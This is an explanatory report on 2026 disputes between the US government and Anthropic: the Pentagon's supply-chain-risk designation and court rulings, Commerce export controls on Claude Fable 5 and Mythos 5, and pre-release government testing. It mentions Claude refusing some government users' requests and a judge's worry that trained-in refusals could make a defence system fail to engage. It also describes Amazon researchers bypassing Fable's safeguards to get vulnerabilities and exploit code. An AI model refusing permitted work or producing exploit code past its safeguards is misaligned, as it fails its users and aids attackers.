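Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. He objected to its use for surveillance because of gaps in current law and because he was concerned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Better models could remove the first objection, but resolving the second depends mostly on Congress. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

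### Why the Pentagon would not accept the limits

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract. He objected mainly that Anthropic's limits gave a supplier a veto over lawful military operations. Under those limits, a company and a commander could also easily disagree about when lawful intelligence work becomes "mass surveillance".

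Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, had a more practical worry, which was that Claude or its maker might let the military down during an operation. He cited two incidents:

- At a meeting on December 4, 2025, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. Michael took this as a demand for an approval role in military decisions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond its usage policy.
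- An Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a software vendor. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that press articles in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, and Michael did not identify any attempt to stop the use.

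Michael has since described Anthropic's limits as broader. In a CNBC interview in November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said the company's terms barred weapons development and "battlefield management applications". RedState, by contrast, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic allowed. Michael may have been thinking of the company's stricter, ordinary commercial terms.

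### The ultimatum and the Defense Production Act

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with any federal agency. The Pentagon might instead, he said, use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. This account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it in court.

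Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept contracts for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. Presidents have mostly used this power for physical goods, such as ventilators in 2020. The Act also lets the government collect information from industry, and President Biden used that authority in 2023 to require AI developers to report safety tests.

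It is unclear whether the government could have used the Act to force Anthropic to remove its limits. The government could have argued that it was ordering a product Anthropic already sold and asking only for priority. Anthropic could have replied that a Claude without limits was a different product, or pointed to Commerce Department rules that generally let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its usual terms of sale. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court has ruled on the question.

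Lin thought the threat undermined the Pentagon's later claims, since officials could hardly believe that Anthropic was both essential to national security and a danger to it. Both could be true, because an army can need a product and distrust the company that makes it. But if officials really feared sabotage, forcing the company to keep supplying the military would have been an odd response.

### From the posts to the formal orders

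On February 26 Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the term. The next day at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies that depended on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful.

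In a post a little over an hour later, Hegseth told the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and declared that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon, a military supplier, from selling the company computing power to serve Anthropic's ordinary customers.

Agencies began to comply that day. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service, and the Treasury and State Departments cut ties with the company soon after.

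Michael finished a four-page risk memo on March 2, and Hegseth made formal determinations under two laws on March 3. Anthropic received letters notifying it of the determinations on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

### Two laws on supply-chain risk

Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it worried that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack. The law lets the defence secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems when there is a risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system.

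The newer law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. A supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond before an agency acts, but the agency can act first if it finds an urgent national security need.

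Either law would plainly apply if an enemy of the United States secretly trained a model to give false coordinates for missile strikes. A friendly developer that openly trains its model to refuse to choose targets is hard to call an "adversary", but it has deliberately changed how its product works. The central question under FASCSA became whether this counts as "manipulating" the product.

Anthropic challenged the two orders in different courts on March 9. It challenged the section 4713 order in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because challenges under that section go straight there. It challenged the other order, along with the announcements by Trump and Hegseth, in the federal district court in San Francisco, where Lin sits.

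### The California rulings

On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction, temporarily barring the government from carrying out the measures challenged in her court. She called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*. The Pentagon's technology chief replied on social media that the ruling contained dozens of factual errors and that the other designation remained in force, Washington Monthly reported.

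Lin gave her final judgment on August 27, after the government had filed its evidence. She found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions, and that the government had not shown it would have acted the same way without that speech. In his post, Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric". In his memo, Michael listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had risen. The Pentagon had accepted the same two limits for two years without calling them a danger.

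The government argued that it would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused the term in private. It also argued that officials would not have kept negotiating after Amodei's public criticism if they had wanted to silence him. Lin instead took the continued talks to mean that officials were willing to make a quiet deal once they had made a public example of the company.

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't see, change or shut off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not contest this. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it. The concern is real, because no test can rule out every hidden behaviour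 in a large model, but it applies equally to Anthropic's competitors.

The law required Hegseth to consider milder measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his letters to Congress did neither. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote it instead. Lin held that the Constitution also entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government labelled it a security risk and barred it from federal work.

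The government had already conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Its lawyers argued that his post had no legal effect, but Lin held that companies had good reason to treat it as an order.

Anthropic did not win everything. Lin rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and ruled for some agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out his order.

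Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued against Lin's decision on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He agreed that national security shouldn't end judicial review, but he thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses of it.

### The appeals court's decision

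The D.C. Circuit favored the Pentagon from the start, refusing on April 8 to suspend the FASCSA order while it considered the case. The judges contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The United States was then fighting Iran. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the ruling "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

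On September 25 the court upheld the FASCSA order by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

Katsas held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that the company did so with "noble intentions", but said the law applies to what a supplier does to a product, whatever its motive. On this reading, manipulation was certain, because Anthropic openly built the restrictions into Claude.

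Katsas also thought the Pentagon had reason to worry. He wrote that a critical defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage" because Anthropic could enforce its contract limits through training, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He noted that Claude had already refused some government users' requests.

This seems to conflict with Lin's finding that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the military usage policy. Timing explains part of the difference, since Anthropic can't control a model after the Pentagon installs it but could train refusals into the next one. However, there is little evidence that the military had encountered such refusals. The refusals Lin discussed occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

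Katsas accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes his timeline. Anthropic had argued for AI limits since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in July 2025. Negotiations continued after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic finally refused the term.

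Anthropic argued that the Pentagon could simply have ended its contract, which would have done less damage to the company's reputation. Katsas doubted this, noting that Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. He also accepted the Pentagon's choice of a "clean break" over a slow review of every system that used Claude, according to the National Law Review.

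**Notice.** The majority held that a chance to contest the decision afterwards was enough, because the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly.

### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress had not given the Pentagon this power. In the FASCSA definition, "or otherwise manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it. For example, nobody thinks a sign forbidding "guns, knives or other items" applies to umbrellas. Henderson would therefore limit "manipulate" to deceptive or subversive acts.

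She added that if any deliberate design choice can count as manipulation, as the majority's reading allows, Congress had no need to mention sabotage or malice in the definition. In her view, Congress wrote the law to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

Her last point was that a contractor that honestly enforces a lawful contract limit would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". According to the National Law Review, the majority's reading could cover everyday cases, such as a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying or send out an update. OpenAI's safety controls on its Pentagon models would presumably be covered too.

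The majority can reply that a broad definition does not make every supplier a target, because the defence secretary must also find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that nothing milder would work. These requirements formally limit the secretary's power, but they would protect suppliers less if courts defer to the secretary on both, as the majority largely did here.

Congress wrote "adversary" in the 2010 law and "any person" in the 2018 law, which somewhat supports the majority. But the change concerns who can pose a risk, while Henderson's argument concerns what that person must do. Her reading would still cover sabotage by "any person."

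She did not discuss whether the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic's speech, because she thought the order was unlawful anyway.

### Where the courts disagree

| Question | Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Does Anthropic fit the definition in section 3252? | No | Did not decide |
| Does it fit the definition in FASCSA? | Did not decide | Yes |
| Did speech cause the government's actions? | Yes, in large part | No, the refused contract term did |
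| Was notice required beforehand? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon properly rule out milder measures? | No | Yes |
| Were Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors lawful? | Agencies could not lawfully carry out the first, and the second had no legal basis | Did not decide |

The two rulings on the definitions can both be right. Katsas himself said Lin had reasonably found that Anthropic had no bad motive, and motive matters under the older law. Both courts accepted that the Pentagon may choose a different AI supplier.

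The disagreement over speech is harder to resolve, because both courts considered events from the same few days. Hegseth threatened the designation on February 24, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and made it depend on the contract term, which supports Katsas's view. Michael's memo supports Lin's view, because he treated Anthropic's behaviour in the press as part of the risk. The legal tests also differed. Lin made the government prove that it would have acted anyway, while Katsas's stated test required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion.

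Lin was also judging measures that reached beyond the Pentagon. The Pentagon could have a contractual reason to remove Claude from its own systems, but that would not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using it.

### What contractors must do now

Lin's permanent injunction protects Anthropic from the section 3252 designation, Trump's government-wide order and Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity. The FASCSA order remains in force, and contractors should treat it as an active requirement, according to a second National Law Review article.

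That order bars contractors from using Anthropic's products for Pentagon work. It applies through a standard contract clause that forbids companies to provide or use a banned product "as part of the performance of the contract". Many defence companies have also been asked to certify that they do not use Claude for such work.

A company that writes missile software therefore can't use Claude on that project, but it can use Claude to build an app for a bank. If an accounting program with Claude built in handles both projects, the company may not know whether it is breaking the rule. The first National Law Review article predicts that some contractors will remove Anthropic's products completely to be safe.

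### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Anthropic says the Pentagon's blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. In the California case, the company instead forecast what it would lose if all the measures stayed in force. It expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and "multiple billions" from its total 2026 revenue.

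Some of the damage is documented. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic's revenue kept growing, but this doesn't show the measures were harmless, because Lin had blocked the broadest of them within a month. The actual loss is probably well below the original forecast, though no published figure separates it from the company's other gains and losses.

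### The government still uses Claude

The Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker. The six-month phase-out allowed some of this use, since the military could not replace Claude immediately.

Other agencies wanted Anthropic's newer technology. After the company announced its cybersecurity model Mythos in April, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, started using it, according to news reports in the court record. Amodei and senior White House officials also discussed working together on Mythos. In May, Michael called the model "a separate national security moment" because it could find and fix weaknesses in software.

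When asked in November whether the Pentagon still used Claude, Michael said not for "war activities" or for "those things that they refuse to do". He did not rule out other uses.

### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either through the same three judges or through the full court. Its petition raises four objections, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic argues that the majority:

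- stretched a law about hostile foreign actors to cover nearly every government contractor
- let the Pentagon skip the law's own protections for suppliers
- departed from the court's earlier rulings on fair notice
- ignored direct evidence of retaliation.

The government opposed the rehearing request on November 18. It said the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That claim is hard to accept because the ruling could apply to any supplier whose product the government can't fully control.

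In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence, however, and appeals courts grant very few requests for rehearing by the full court.

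By early December 2026 the court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Even if it does, the exclusion will stay in force during the rehearing unless the judges also grant the suspension that Anthropic failed to get in April.

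## How did the government take two released models offline?

The Pentagon could keep Anthropic out of defence work, but it could not stop the company from selling Claude to everyone else. The Commerce Department has broader power because American companies need its permission to export sensitive technology. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Commerce barred foreign nationals from using them without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

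### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Some items need a licence because they are on a published list, while others need one only for particular countries, buyers or uses.

The definition in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* covers both sending an item out of the United States and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The idea is that the person can take the knowledge abroad. If an engineer in Texas shows a controlled chip design to a visiting colleague from India, the law treats the design as exported to India. Reading plans, having a conversation or getting hands-on training can count as a release, according to *Deemed Export*, a guide from Stanford's SLAC laboratory. Lawful permanent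 residents of the United States don't count as foreign persons.

The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A company can therefore let a foreign employee in Boston run a finished program, but it may need a licence to show that employee the source code.

AI models fit these categories badly. A model's weights are fairly easy to treat as technology, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. But people who use Claude never receive its weights; they send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes this as access to a capability crossing the border while the technology stays in the United States.

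### Letters to a single company

BIS usually controls a technology by publishing a rule. When it wants to act faster, it can send one company an is-informed letter requiring a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies at once, and the government does not publish the letter.

Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A typical letter might require a manufacturer to get a licence before supplying a particular Chinese factory. The manufacturer would lose that customer but could keep selling to others. The letter works as a stopgap, since public restrictions often follow.

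Nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before June 2026. The administration had moved away from such controls in May 2025, when the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a Biden-era AI export rule that would have controlled some model weights. The department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

### Eighteen days in June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable to the public on June 9 with strong filters against requests that could help hackers. It gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

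Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. He told the company to apply for a licence before giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not set out the evidence for this.

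Anthropic's other models stayed available. The company's technical staff met with officials almost every day, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 specified American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He also exempted those institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own from the controls. His letter did not mention Fable. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

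Only some of Mythos's previous users regained access. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other American and international partners. Officials still had a say in who could use the model, even though the licence requirement had ended.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick's June 30 letter listed three commitments by Anthropic, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing the government over the controls. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

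Anthropic's announcement that day was more specific. The company promised to:

- give designated government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models
- tell the government quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and share its reports on threats before publishing them
- provide staff and computing power for joint security research
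- work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary testing standard.

It is unclear how much of this Anthropic conceded because of the controls. The company had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and it said the list combined existing work with new proposals. The list does not give officials a veto over a release. But the full terms of Lutnick's three commitments are not public, so outsiders can't tell what would count as breaking them.

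The controls led Anthropic to work with the government on training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique that had worried officials. Anthropic says the classifier stops that technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. This change to the product is much clearer evidence of government influence than anything that followed the order against "woke AI".

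### Why did Commerce act?

Both sides agree that someone found a way around Fable's safeguards. They disagree about how dangerous it was and how Anthropic responded.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the fullest version of the government's account, given by David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

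Anthropic called the bypass narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order. It said the demonstration had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model impossible to bypass, so recalling models for flaws like this one would stop nearly all new releases.

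Anthropic later confirmed that the finding came from Amazon researchers, who got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If those results are right, the controls did little to keep this capability from Chinese intelligence.

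The public evidence on the severity of the bypass favours Anthropic. Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they cover only what was in Amazon's report. A determined attacker might have achieved more with the same technique, but the government has not published a test that shows this, and most of the outside security experts who commented publicly sided with Anthropic.

The evidence on whether Anthropic refused to act is more mixed. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. That supports part of Sacks's account, and it fits Anthropic's view that the flaw did not justify a recall. But Anthropic had a new classifier ready within 18 days, which suggests it did not refuse to fix the flaw. A person close to the company told Reuters that the administration first contacted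 Anthropic on June 12, the day of the letter. If so, Anthropic had a few hours to respond.

Several other details come from unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House. The person close to Anthropic also said the government had approved Fable's launch after testing it, but on the record the company says only that the government helped test the safeguards. Semafor reported that officials thought one Mythos partner, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company, was too closely linked to China. That could explain why Lutnick also restricted Mythos, whose approved users would have little reason to bypass Fable's safeguards.

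Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic again. Hegseth praised the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to remove the company, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models in the same way. But Hegseth did not issue the order, and Commerce withdrew it in less than three weeks. Anthropic was also not the only developer under pressure. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6, though the government had requested this rather than ordered it.

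### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's order depended on treating the use of a model as an export. BIS had taken a different view of cloud services in three published opinions.

In the first, BIS (2009) concluded that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the export rules, because the provider sends the user no product, software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about users' nationality. The second, from 2011, dealt with cloud computing and deemed exports, including the position of providers' foreign staff, according to DeButts (2014). The third, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), found no export of software when a foreign customer uses a program on an American server without downloading it. All three were still on BIS's *Advisory Opinions* page in August 2026.

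These opinions don't settle the question. Each answers one company's inquiry about particular facts, none of which involved a model that writes exploit code. Under the 2014 opinion, using cloud software also might involve an export of technology, even though no software is exported.

That exception gives Commerce its most promising argument. The regulations define technology partly as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers could meet this definition, such as answers that help someone build a controlled hacking tool. But this would justify controls on only those answers, and Lutnick restricted the whole model, including harmless uses such as help with recipes and tax forms. He would have to argue that Fable's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, a factual point he and Anthropic disputed.

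Commerce could also point to distillation, in which a competitor asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument weak, because the deemed-export rule excludes object code even though a skilled programmer can likewise work backwards from it to something like source code. BIS has also said that potential access to a technology alone is not a release.

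Commerce had a stronger case for applying the controls to Anthropic's foreign employees, at least those who work directly with the weights. But Lutnick exempted them from the Mythos controls on June 26. Without the exemption, some of the researchers needed to fix the model could have lost access to it.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of restricted technology. The bill was still pending when Lutnick sent his letter. The vote suggests that the House thought BIS lacked this power, although one chamber's vote in 2026 is limited evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

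### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Even if using a model counts as an export, Commerce needed authority to require a licence for it. Lutnick cited a section of the 2018 act, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), and a regulation, EAR 744.22(b). The letter seems to exceed a limit in each.

The section of the act lets Commerce control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It allows temporary controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which describes an is-informed letter well. But the text in Title 50 of the U.S. Code applies this power to technology that the government has already identified through a process involving several departments and a public comment period. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the power before.

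In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). He explained that, unlike licence applications, is-informed letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That is a reasonable defence of such letters in general, but it does not explain how Fable and Mythos became identified technologies under this section.

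The section Lutnick cited also forbids Commerce to use it against anything protected by 50 U.S.C. 1702(b), which shields "informational materials" such as publications from certain sanctions. The Harvard essay, by contrast, treats this protection as a limit on sanctions that the export regulations lack. A court would still have to decide whether a model or its answers are informational materials.

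The regulation avoids the identification problem because BIS can use it for any item that the export rules cover, but its narrow purpose is a weakness. According to BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, BIS must find an unacceptable risk that specific exports will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Lutnick's order, however, covered a Canadian programmer in Toronto and a French doctor in Chicago.

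He could reply that blocking users in a few countries would achieve little because foreign spies can open accounts anywhere under false names. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding some factual basis. But the firm knows of no precedent for using this regulation against every foreign person in the world.

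The section of the act could support a worldwide control only after a process that Commerce apparently skipped. The regulation lets BIS act immediately, but against a narrower danger. Both provisions also require an export, so the legal case for the order looks weak, at least as it applied to ordinary users.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that makes software for lawyers, sued the government over the order on June 23. Legion had built its product around Fable, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. It said the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It argued that the order exceeded the 2018 act and that Fable and its answers were protected informational materials.

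Legion dropped the case after the controls ended, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court ruled on the order, so Commerce could use the same theory against another developer. A future challenge may also end without a ruling, because officials can withdraw a letter before a judge decides the legal question.

Kessler would not confirm or deny in his testimony that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, Commerce's AI testing centre. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Strong safeguards can still have a serious vulnerability, but if Anthropic is reporting CAISI's view accurately,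 the government should explain what its evaluation found before June 12.

### How one letter can work like a licensing law

In June, Anthropic needed the government's permission to keep a released model on the market, although no statute requires an AI developer to get a licence before releasing a model.

The ban on foreign nationals had this effect because Anthropic serves users worldwide and does not know their citizenship. Location is a poor substitute, since the order covered a German student in Boston but not an American in Berlin. If a model had 100 million users and half were foreign nationals, a nationality check that caught 99% of them would still let 500,000 through, and each could expose the company to penalties. Shutting the models down was the only safe way to comply quickly, so Americans lost access too.

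A licence application was unlikely to succeed, because BIS reviews applications under the military-intelligence regulation with a "presumption of denial", meaning it expects to refuse them. Anthropic's practical option was to negotiate, and Lutnick could decide as he went along what would satisfy him.

The letter also served as a warning to other developers. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward under the June 2 executive order, which sets up a voluntary review of new models. Kessler replied that any developer staying outside that process was now aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting its models. Other developers may therefore offer their models for review without receiving a letter themselves.

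### What a statute would add

On June 18, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence Commerce had, whether other models could do the same things, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and what the company would have to do to get the controls lifted. A company facing a shutdown would want these answers, and a statute could require the government to give them before it acts or soon afterwards.

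Congress could set the level of danger that justifies blocking a model, name the agency that decides, and require that agency to apply the same test to every developer. It could also give developers a deadline to fix the model and a right to appeal. Under such a law, Commerce would have had to compare Fable with the other models that Anthropic says could produce the same results.

Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that officials should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". A law granting this power could give the government more authority than it has now by removing the doubt about whether using a model is an export.

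The argument for the letter is that it was fast. If a bypass let criminals attack hospitals or power stations, the government could not wait months for public comments on a rule. A statute could let the government act quickly through an emergency order that expired after, say, 14 days unless officials showed their evidence to a judge. Under such a statute, the dispute over Fable would have reached a court at about the time Lutnick was approving his list of trusted partners.

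Commerce could make its approach more predictable even without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS use an existing category for newly controlled technologies to publish a temporary control describing the capabilities that concern it. Developers could then check a model against it before release. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

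## How voluntary are pre-release reviews and safety pledges?

The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic was an order backed by penalties, but officials more often ask companies to cooperate. AI developers have agreed to let government testers examine their models before release, and in 2026 Trump added a review process led by security agencies and a safety pledge signed at the White House. No law requires developers to take part in any of these, but a company deciding whether to participate also has to consider what else the government could do to it.

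### From the 2023 commitments to CAISI

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the Biden White House that they would test their models for security risks before release, partly with outside experts. There were no penalties for breaking the promise, and each company decided how much testing was enough. The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute later that year. The institute formed testing partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

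The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, but its staff kept testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations.

Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with weaker safeguards or none. If testers had only the public version and it refused to write malicious code, they would learn that the safeguard worked but not what the model could do without it.

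CAISI's staff can tell a developer about a problem, but they can't demand access, delay a release or order a fix. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to them. It also notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AI Security Institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, but its budget is also only about an eighth of the British institute's, at $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

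### The June 2 order, step by step

Trump created a separate process on June 2, 2026. It covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities, and the text of his order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set it up:

1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of a model's cyber capabilities.
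2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on meets that threshold.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
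5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, not when the public does. A developer that handed over a model on September 1 might give it to partners on October 1, and the order doesn't limit how long it stays with them.

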